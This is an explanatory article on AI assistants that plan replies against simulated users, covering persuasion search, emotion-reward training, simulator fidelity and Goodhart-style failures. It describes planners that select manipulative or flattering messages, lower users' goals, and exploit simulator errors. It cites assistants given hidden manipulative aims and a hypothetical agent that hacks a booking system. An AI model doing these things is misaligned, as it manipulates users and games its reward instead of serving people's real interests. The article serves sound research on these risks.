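# Planning against simulated human responses and the incentive to manipulate

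## Planning with a model of how people will respond

A computer program that talks with people can choose what to say by predicting how the listener would react to each possible reply and picking the one with the best predicted reaction. Engineers have treated conversation as this kind of planning problem since the 1990s, at first using hand-built or small statistical models of the listener. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on a huge body of human writing to continue text, have made the method much more general. The kind of model that powers an assistant can also write the user's side of the conversation, so a developer can test an assistant's replies on a simulated user thousands of times before a real person sees one.

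A program that compares only predicted reactions may favor a message because the prediction is wrong. It may also favor one because the prediction is right and the message manipulates the person, for instance by talking them out of what they wanted. The program counts both as successes, and better engineering can fix only the first problem.

A planner is any procedure that compares actions by their predicted results and picks the highest-scoring one. A user simulator is a model, now usually a language model, that produces the replies, choices or ratings a person would give. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places user simulators in a wider family of "text world models", which take a situation and a candidate action and describe what would follow. The description might be a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. Unlike an ordinary chatbot's answer,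 it predicts the result of a particular step the program could take, which is the information a planner needs.

### The formal definition

Write *a* for an action, such as a message or a recommendation, and *h* for the human response to it, which may be a single rating or the whole rest of a conversation. The user simulator supplies p(h | a), the probability of each response given the action. A scoring rule R(h) turns a response into a number. The planner then chooses

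a* = argmaxₐ E[R(h)], with h drawn from p(h | a).

The planner picks the action whose simulated responses have the highest average score. This average is the action's simulated score. No program can add up the scores of every possible response, so in practice the planner samples a few responses h₁, …, hₙ for each action and estimates its simulated score as the mean of R(h₁), …, R(hₙ).

R depends only on the response, so two messages that draw the same response get the same score, whatever else they do to the reader. The response depends in turn on the human state θ, which is everything in a person that affects how they judge and choose, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A message can change θ before the person answers, so p(h | a) = Σ p(h | a, θ) p(θ | a), where the sum runs over the states the person might be in after the message. The planner can raise its score through either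 factor, and the formula has no term that penalises a message for changing θ.

Developers choose R differently. It may be the simulated person's own verdict, a decision such as whether to donate money, or a separate judge's score for the simulated conversation. Developers also differ in how they search for the best *a*.

### Sampling replies and keeping the best

In the simplest planner, a language model writes a handful of candidate replies, the user simulator writes reactions to each, and a scoring rule uses those reactions to rank the candidates. The program then sends the top one. Simulating more reactions per candidate makes the average scores steadier, and writing more candidates gives the planner more options. Li and colleagues describe this pattern as propose, simulate, score.

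*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by the conversation that follows it, because a good reaction to one message may be a poor guide to how the conversation ends. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user for up to two more turns. The system samples three such continuations and averages their scores. Each score covers the whole conversation and includes no rating from the simulated user. It combines how well the result matches a reference solution with a language-model judge's rating of engagement, minus a penalty for length.

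In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B asks which word-splitter the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness favoured A, but B had a much higher look-ahead score because, in the simulated continuations, the user's answer led to working code.

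Wu and colleagues used the look-ahead scores to train a model with eight billion parameters, partly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so the finished assistant answers without simulating anyone. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Planning against a simulated person can therefore produce an assistant that real people like better, at least for work where the scoring rule rewards roughly what the user wants.

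### Searching a tree of conversations

The outcome of persuasion or negotiation depends on the order of moves, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of turns. With seven kinds of move per turn, five turns allow 7⁵ = 16,807 sequences, and the other person could reply to each move in many ways. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, handles this by exploring promising branches more often than poor ones.

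Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, applied it to conversation with no training at all. Their system, GDP-Zero, used ChatGPT for every part: the persuader, the person on the receiving end, the guess at which moves were worth trying, and the estimate of how well things were going. The task was to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. The search repeats four steps:

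1. Selection. Starting from the present conversation, the search follows the moves with the highest value of Q + c·√(ΣN)/(1 + N). Q is the average score of a move so far, N counts how often the search has tried it, ΣN adds up the tries of all the moves at that point, and c is a constant. The second part shrinks as N grows, so neglected moves get a turn.
2. Expansion. When the search reaches the edge of the explored tree, it samples ChatGPT fifteen times for a likely next move and adds the possible moves as new branches.
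3. Evaluation. The program appends a direct question about donating and samples ten replies from the simulated user. A refusal counts −1, an agreement +1, and milder reactions fall between. The ten replies together give the position its value.
4. Backpropagation. The program passes this value back along the path and updates the averages.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program makes the move that the search tried most often. The refinement that mattered most in tests was to store only a sequence of moves at each point in the tree, such as an emotional appeal and then a fact, without the exact words. The program writes up to three versions of the dialogue for each point, so that one improbable simulated reply does not distort its evaluation of all the moves that follow.

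With ChatGPT as judge, GDP-Zero's replies became more persuasive as it searched more. They beat ChatGPT's unplanned replies 50.7% of the time after 5 rounds of search and 59.3% after 50, but 50 rounds took over twelve minutes. For live conversations, Yu and colleagues used 10 rounds, which took about 35 seconds a turn. The 40 people who talked with GDP-Zero rated it more convincing than 35 others rated plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The manipulation ratings are hard to interpret because they came from people the system had just tried to persuade.

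Later work has kept the simulated user but changed the search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, simulate whole dialogues, find the best sequence of moves, raise the probability of those moves and repeat. A solved case earns 1 point, less 0.001 for each turn. With a model of only 0.6 billion parameters writing both sides, their planner outperformed ChatGPT. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) uses tree search to decide which of several language models should answer next, and simulates the conversation under each option until the simulated user ends it or it reaches a length limit. The simulated user can also be very crude. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), it is a rule that looks up the answer in a table of candidate items, so each step of the search takes little compute.

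### Training against the simulator

A developer can also do the search in advance, through reinforcement learning. The assistant holds many conversations with the simulator, receives a reward for each, and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded replies more likely. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the user in this set-up as the environment's transition function, the rule that turns the assistant's last message into the next state of the conversation. Changing the simulator therefore changes the environment the assistant trains in.

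In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a system at the Chinese company Tencent that comes close to a literal R(h). After every reply, a language model playing a distressed user writes out how the reply would make that user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and composes an answer. A conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 scenarios, and its average score on an emotional-support benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

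These numbers measure success with a simulated person. By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and the benchmark. How much of such a gain carries over to people depends on the simulator. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with 283 participants. The assistant trained against a language model that only role-played a user had a 51% win rate over the untrained assistant, while the one trained against a model fitted to real users' messages had a 58% win rate.

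### Direct and amortised optimisation

GDP-Zero and RLVER both search for messages that get good simulated responses, but at different times. GDP-Zero performs direct optimisation, searching for the best move in the current conversation and starting afresh at the next turn. RLVER performs amortised optimisation, in which training produces a mapping from situations to replies that the assistant later applies. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) defines the technique as learning to predict the solutions to problems that come up repeatedly in similar form, and reports that it can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one anew. Training requires a lot of computation, but the developer does it once and every later use draws on the result.

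Let J(a, x) be the simulated score of action *a* in situation *x*. A direct optimiser computes argmaxₐ J(a, x) for each *x* it faces. An amortised optimiser fits the parameters φ of a function f so that J(f(x), x) is high on average over the training situations, then evaluates f(x) for each new *x*.

A direct optimiser with more time to search can find an action unlike any produced before, provided the predicted response is good enough. An amortised system tends to stay near what training rewarded, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how well the mapping generalises. Some researchers see this as a reason to think amortised systems are safer. The argument has some force for a model that imitates a fixed collection of human answers, but much less for reinforcement learning against a simulator, because there the assistant generates its own training examples. If it produces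 a manipulative reply that scores well, training makes such replies more likely.

Many systems mix the two. *CollabLLM* samples and ranks replies to build training data, and GDP-Zero uses a trained network's guesses to decide where to search. The best version of RLVER wrote out reasoning about its reply strategy before each answer and scored 79.2, against 61.7 for the same training without that step. A model that reasons at length about how a user will take its next message is doing a little direct optimisation, even without a separate search algorithm.

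### Why a search leaves the training data behind

A pretrained predictor learns from examples that people produced for ordinary reasons, but a planner uses it to choose actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting mismatch for robots. The paper's world model learns to predict the next state from recordings of expert behaviour. The planner then selects actions solely because they improve the predicted outcome, whether or not an expert would take them. It therefore gives the model sequences that the recordings never contained, where the predictions are least reliable, and small errors grow from one step to the next.

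In one maze task, they found this gap between prediction and reality when the planner followed the model's gradients, but almost none when it sampled actions and kept the best. Sampling doesn't always prevent the gap, though. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a sampling planner on another navigation task. The planner's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search and fell to 0.39 after 30, even though the outcomes the model predicted kept improving.

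Neither experiment involved people, but the mismatch carries over to conversation. A language model is trained on replies to messages that humans or earlier assistants chose to send, which are a small fraction of the messages a planner could consider. Li and colleagues report the corresponding failure in language-model simulators used for training. As the assistant encounters unfamiliar situations, the simulated responses drift away from anything the real environment would return.

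In recorded conversations, a message is also evidence about the situation it came from, so a predictor that is accurate for messages people chose to send can fail when a planner chooses the message. Warm congratulations, for example, usually follow good news and get cheerful replies. A predictor that has learned this pattern may forecast a cheerful reply even when the planner congratulates someone who has nothing to celebrate.

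### A fitness coach and three messages

This invented example shows how these errors differ from the other way a message can score well. In January, a user tells a coaching program that she wants to run ten kilometres by spring, but by March she has fallen behind. The program can send one of three messages, and its score R is the rating out of ten that she gives afterwards.

The first message honestly tells her that she is behind but could still reach ten kilometres with a plan of three runs a week. The second reassures her that she is doing wonderfully and that distances do not matter. She believes it, gives up on the ten kilometres and feels content. The third contains a phrase that makes no sense to her, but an accident of training leads the user simulator to predict that it will delight her.

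| Message | Simulated rating | Real rating | Rating by her original goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reassurance that lowers her goals | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Odd phrase | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows how the woman would have rated each message's outcome in January, when she still wanted to run ten kilometres.

A planner that uses this simulator sends the odd phrase, which has the highest score in the first column, 9. That phrase is the only one of the three messages that the simulator gets wrong. With a perfect simulator, the first column would match the second, the odd phrase would drop to 2, and the planner would send the reassurance, which does earn an 8. The planner would choose the honest plan only if it scored the messages by the last column. That requires changing R, not the simulator, because p(h | a) is already correct.

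The example assumes that her original goals are the right standard, but they might not be. If she had injured a knee in February, a message that persuaded her to give up the ten kilometres could have been good advice, and it would be unfair to judge it by a low number in the last column.

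## How closely language models simulate people

The fitness coach's simulator was wrong about one of the three messages, and the planner chose that one. How often real simulators cause such failures depends on their fidelity, which is how closely their output matches the responses of the people they simulate. A simulator can have one kind of fidelity and lack another.

Conversational fidelity is how closely a model matches the way people talk, including the length of their messages, how much they reveal at once, and what they do when an assistant makes a mistake. Rating fidelity is how closely it matches the way people judge a conversation afterwards. Influence fidelity is how closely it matches the way people's beliefs, and therefore their responses, change with what the assistant tells them. In the notation of the previous section, influence fidelity concerns p(θ | a), the human state after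 a message.

A planner needs influence fidelity above all, because it compares messages. If a simulator rates every conversation two points too high, the planner still picks the right message, because the ranking stays the same. Errors that differ from one message to the next mislead it. A simulator could match the average length, politeness and rating of human replies exactly and still be useless for planning if its replies did not vary with the message as people's do.

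Most tests nevertheless measure how well simulators reproduce what people say and the ratings they give, largely because these data are easy to get. Archives hold millions of real chatbot conversations, so researchers can cut one off before a user's turn, have the simulator write that turn, and compare it with what the user wrote. Ratings require only one survey at the end. Measuring influence takes more work because researchers have to recruit people, ask what they believe before and after they read the messages, and ideally assign the messages at random.

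*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) scores simulators on naturalness, mimicry and coverage. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses a language model to judge how closely a simulated user resembles the original one. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests more narrowly whether the simulated user carries out the role that a benchmark specifies, and reports violations in nearly a quarter of the conversations that counted as successes. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring influence, because it compares how users' feedback changes after the assistant makes an error, as well as the kinds of action users take and the share of information they supply.

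### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people in the same role. The study used τ-bench, which tests how well an AI assistant handles customer service for an airline and a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the assistant a database, tools and a company policy. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do it, in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks, and asked them to rate the assistant afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The assistant ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

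Their User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. If a count comes to M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H),

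which is 100 when the two agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

The fifth score compares how often the assistant succeeds with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and took the difference between the two success rates in each band. They then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks, and subtracted the average from 1. For the sixth score, people and models rated the same conversations, and the score falls as the average distance between their answers grows.

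People score 92.7 on this index rather than 100 because the three groups differed somewhat from one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best simulator on this component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 (GPT-5-mini) |
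| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) |
| Assistant's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The simulated customers were too cooperative. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When asked for his name and postcode, one participant typed only those, and he took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it had no order number, and finished in three turns. When the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, a participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do. The simulators' cooperation makes the assistant's work easier. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

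The simulated ratings were also too generous. In Zhou and colleagues' close examination of GPT-5.1, the model rated the assistant's human-likeness above people's ratings by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. Uniformly positive ratings give a planner little basis for choosing a good reply over a mediocre one, though inflating every rating by the same amount would do no harm because the ranking would stay the same. Replacing the ratings with an automatic check doesn't solve this. τ-bench passes a task if the database ends up in the expected state, but people considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful.

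Among OpenAI's models, stronger ones simulated people better, with the index rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among other developers' models, fidelity did not reliably rise with general capability, which the study measured using a public ranking of chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful, patient and clear, which customers often are not.

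In a small trial, instructions to behave more like a customer did not fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its politeness moved towards the human level, but it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training on human conversations has helped more. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained simulator scored 75.4 overall. The simulator nearly matched people in reactions to errors (93.2 against 93.5) but remained far off in style (46.4) and ratings (70.0). *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark and found large gains over Claude Opus 5 in how information flows through a conversation and in its pacing. But training does not guarantee improvement, as the four specialised simulators among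 the original 31 scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

These figures come from mostly English-speaking Americans who were playing a part, and a customer whose purifier is really broken may be even less patient. A more basic limitation for planning is that the behavioural scores compare averages over whole sets of conversations, so a simulator could get every average right while pushing back at the wrong moments.

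### Reactions to agreement and disagreement

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with recorded conversations in which a chatbot challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Each simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then judged whether the message pushed back.

Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the chatbot challenged them and 8.2% after it endorsed their view. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, pushed back in 27.1% of cases after either, which was too often overall and showed no sensitivity to whether the chatbot agreed with the user. Other recent models pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, as people did, but their overall rates were even higher. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, and GPT-6.1 Sol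 after 33.8% and 25.6%. The newest models therefore still differ from people, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the real users' overall rate.

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. In one case, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails.

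This difference could reverse a planner's choice. When the judge considered the user mistaken, real users pushed back 19.3% of the time if the chatbot corrected the mistake and 12.2% if it endorsed it, so a planner trying to avoid pushback would do better to agree. Users simulated by Luna pushed back 21.1% and 58.1% of the time, so the same planner would correct the mistake. In this case, a more accurate simulator would make the assistant less honest by rewarding flattery. The comparison is rough because the corrections and endorsements came from different conversations and were not randomly assigned.

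Huang also tried two remedies. Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar conversations brought its overall rate closer to theirs but left it just as insensitive to agreement. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown worked better. This lowered the rate at which it objected to endorsements of false claims from 56.6% to 41.3%, but it still disputed challenges it judged wrong.

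### Predicting changes of belief

The pushback people write may reveal little about whether they have changed their minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured the change directly in the PUPPET study, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Each of the 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, chose an everyday question to discuss with an assistant running on GPT-4o. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. Someone who asked whether to start investing, for example, rated how far they agreed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high.

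Shen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six versions of the assistant. Four had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on the assistant, and two had a benign one. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. Three of the six versions also drew on a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, but the changes were very uneven, with a median close to zero.

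Four language models then read each conversation, together with the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second rating.

| Predictor | Correlation with the real change | Average size of error, in points | Average error with its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
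| "No change" for everyone | none | 15.7 | not reported |

The correlations show that the predictions contained information about whose views changed and in which direction, but they were poor forecasts for any one person. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, and only GPT-4o had a clearly smaller average error than a baseline that assumes nobody changes their mind. That baseline is hard to improve on when so many people's views barely change.

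The models erred in different directions. GPT-4o predicted too little change, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a tendency to treat people's beliefs as more stable than they are. Gemini and Llama predicted too much change. DeepSeek's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out on average, but its typical error was as large as the others'. Adding the participants' profiles raised DeepSeek's correlation to 0.42 and made little difference to the other models. Accuracy also varied with the kind of influence. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when a personalised assistant had a harmful aim, but all four models did worst when a personalised assistant had a benign aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34.

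A planner faces a harder task than these models did. The models read the finished conversation, including the participant's replies, and people who are changing their minds often show signs of it in what they write. A planner also has to predict those replies, before it sends anything. But the four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well predict better.

Recruited participants can also report their beliefs during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's stated views and asked people to rate their beliefs again after each message. About half hardly changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a good deal early on and then went part of the way back, which a single rating at the end would not show.

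Language models that simply played the person did not reproduce these patterns. A language-model judge scored their conversations and belief ratings at about 64 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real people. Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that keeps θ explicit as a small network of related beliefs, for example that short videos shorten attention spans and that social media make people stupid. When a message arrives, one language model splits it into separate claims, and each claim adjusts the relevant beliefs. Another language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. This simulator scored 81. Giving an ordinary language model the same network in its prompt, without the step-by-step updating, brought no improvement.

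A score of 81 means that the belief changes look human to a judge, which is weaker than predicting what a particular person will do. The comparison still matters for planning, because the ranking of leading models as persuaders changed with the simulator, and the plainly prompted simulator was too easily persuaded by a naive persuader. A planner that used such a simulation to choose between two arguments could pick a different one if the simulator changed, even when addressing the same people.

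### Ordinary messages and selected ones

All these tests average over messages that no planner produced. PUPPET's messages came from one assistant following fixed instructions, and Shen and colleagues deliberately left out extreme and high-stakes situations. Even a very good result on such messages would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate about the one message a planner picks out of thousands, because the planner favours messages that the simulator overrates.

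The effect appears even when a simulator has no bias. Suppose ten messages are equally good, and the simulator's error on each is independent and random, averaging zero with a standard deviation of one point. The message with the highest simulated score will look, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is. With a thousand equally good messages, the average overestimate is about 3.2 points. Searching more messages makes the simulator's estimate for the chosen one worse, even though its accuracy on a randomly drawn message is unchanged.

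A simulator's errors are probably spread unevenly across messages, since its predictions are least reliable for messages unlike its training data. If it badly overrates one message in a thousand, a test on 200 ordinary messages will most likely miss the fault. A search through 10,000 candidates would turn up about ten such messages and rank them near the top.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction for benchmarks. An assistant that does well with a simulated user has shown only that it can handle that simulator, and agreement among several simulators cannot replace testing with people. They suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. For a planner, that smaller set would have to include the messages it selected and people's responses to them, because its simulator is most likely to be wrong about those messages.

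## Plans that work only on the simulated person

The odd phrase in the fitness coach example is a case of simulator exploitation, in which the planner picks an action because the simulator wrongly predicts that real people will respond well to it. The damage depends mostly on the size of the simulator's worst errors and which messages they affect.

### Choosing the maximum selects for error

For each message, write

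U = V + X,

where U is the simulated score, V is the message's true value (the average score of real people's responses), and X is the simulator's error. The planner sees only U. If all the messages were equally good, error alone would decide the winner. When V varies too, the winner usually owes its place partly to each.

Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Their sum, U, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The planner scores 100 messages and sends the one with the highest U. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winning simulated score averages about √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of a given total on average. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.77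 on average, and the other 1.77 is error.

The search was still worthwhile. A random message has a true value of 0 on average and the best of the 100 has 2.51, so the planner gets about 71% of the available gain. But the simulated score of the message it chose is twice the true value.

More generally, if σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors, then

E[V | U] = U · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

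Halving the standard deviation of the errors raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24, and doubling it instead lowers the true value to 1.12. Averaging more simulated responses to each message reduces the sampling noise in X but not the simulator's bias about that message.

### When a few errors are very large

When errors are normally distributed, a longer search keeps finding better messages, although the simulated score exaggerates the improvement. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

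If a message's value V and the simulation's error X are both normal, a simulated score of 10 is about ten billion times more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an average message with an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of a good message. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, most are about as small as before, but an error above 10 occurs in roughly one in a thousand messages. A score of 10 then almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary message.

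The table gives the average result of searching different numbers of messages. The true values follow a standard normal distribution throughout.

| Messages searched | Simulated score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Simulated score, heavy-tailed errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 30 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 140 | 0.03 |

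With heavy-tailed errors, the planner that searches a million messages does little better than one that picks at random, even though its simulated score is higher than ever. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of a message with a simulated score above some threshold falls back to the average of all messages as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, the expected true value instead grows without limit, as long as the true values have no upper limit.

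Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on the messages' true values. In one of their examples, the simulator is exactly right about every message whose true value is above 1 or below −1, and makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 about those in between. Its errors average zero at every true value. Yet a message that scores 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error than one really worth 6, which is about a one-in-a-billion event. As the planner searches more, it becomes more likely to choose a mediocre message.

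Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate a reply. The scores of 16,000 replies from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normal. Random strings of text gave an ambiguous result for one of the models, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring, but earlier researchers had found that optimising hard against small reward models makes replies worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the replies' true value. A user simulator could also behave differently from a reward model, because it has to predict a person's reply before anything scores it.

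A fixed rating scale limits how large errors can be, which rules out the catastrophic result in its strict form, but this helps little when the planner sends only the highest-rated message. If the best honest message scores 8 out of 10 and a meaningless one scores 10 by mistake, the planner sends the meaningless one.

### How a nearly correct model of people misleads

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes how a scoring rule R learned from human feedback can fit ordinary replies and fail on optimised ones. People like a few emojis in a reply, so R gives emojis a positive weight, and the optimised assistant puts them everywhere. The same could happen with persuasion. A little persuasion helps a tutor lead a student to the right answer, and if the training data contain only a little, R won't reflect people's objections to heavy persuasion.

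Such an error can grow quickly. Suppose that k emojis change people's ratings by 0.5k − 0.05k² points, and that the training replies contain at most three emojis each. A rule that adds 0.4 points per emoji is never wrong by more than 0.15 points on those replies. For a reply with twenty emojis, it predicts a gain of 8 points, but the real effect is a loss of 10.

Dragan also points to mistakes in the feedback itself. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and approves. A simulator would be correct to predict this approval, so the error is in R.

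The effect of a small modelling error depends on where it falls. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour. They showed that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that make the inferred goals arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour, so improving the model reliably helps. Planning makes the bad case more relevant, because a planner's search selects for inputs where the model's errors make a plan look best.

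*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of such a wrong inference. A common default model assumes that people choose better options more often, with some random mistakes. A person who looks only a few steps ahead will walk to a small nearby reward and never see a larger one farther away. Under the default model, this choice is evidence that the person values the small reward almost as much as the larger one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

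Errors also accumulate over a conversation, because each wrong reply changes what comes next. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on the damage. Let δ be the difference between the simulated and the real user's response probabilities, added up over all possible responses, and suppose it is the same at every turn. If each turn earns at most R_max in reward, the simulated and real totals over H turns differ by at most

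R_max · δ · H(H + 1)/2.

With δ = 0.02, the worst-case gap is 6% of the maximum possible total after 5 turns and 21% after 20. But a developer cannot measure δ once and rely on it afterwards, because it is an average over this particular assistant's conversations with real users. Training changes what the assistant says and may move it towards messages on which δ is larger.

### What happens to agents trained on simulated users

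In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test at the Chinese company Baidu. They used reinforcement learning to train a customer-service agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words, so the customer at 0.1 responded to a given message in nearly the same way every time. The agent's reward came from a database check rather than the customer's opinion.

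The agent trained at low temperature, with the predictable customer, learned faster and earned higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with a different simulated customer, GPT-4.1. On shop tasks, the low-temperature agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with DeepSeek as the customer. The high-temperature agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the other's. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the low-temperature agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from one particular model. No real people took part, so the test shows overfitting to one simulated customer but not how either agent would do with a human. It also shows that an objective check at the end does not prevent exploitation, because the agent can still rely on unrealistic help from the simulated customer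 during the task.

Suh and colleagues tested their assistant with real people as well as simulated ones. After training against a role-playing language model, the assistant improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model, as scored by language-model judges. In conversations with a simulator fitted to real messages, the same training raised the score less, from 60.9 to 72.9. With people, the trained assistant did no better than the untrained one. The human study measured a win rate instead of a judge's score and covered only writing tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, simulator exploitation would produce a gain that shrinks when the simulator changes and disappears with people. Less sinister explanations also fit. For example, the assistant may have learned to serve unusually tidy and cooperative users and gained nothing useful for other ones.

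Wang and colleagues describe how an agreeable simulator lets an assistant succeed with plans that would fail on a real person. When the assistant proposes a bad edit to a document, a human user would reject it, but the simulated user accepts it with a compliment. Some simulators also reveal the correct answer, which is in their instructions. Training then rewards the assistant for whatever prompts the compliment or the leak. To fix this, Wang and colleagues fitted the simulator to recorded human conversations before training the assistant, and they report better results than with a simulator that only follows a prompt.

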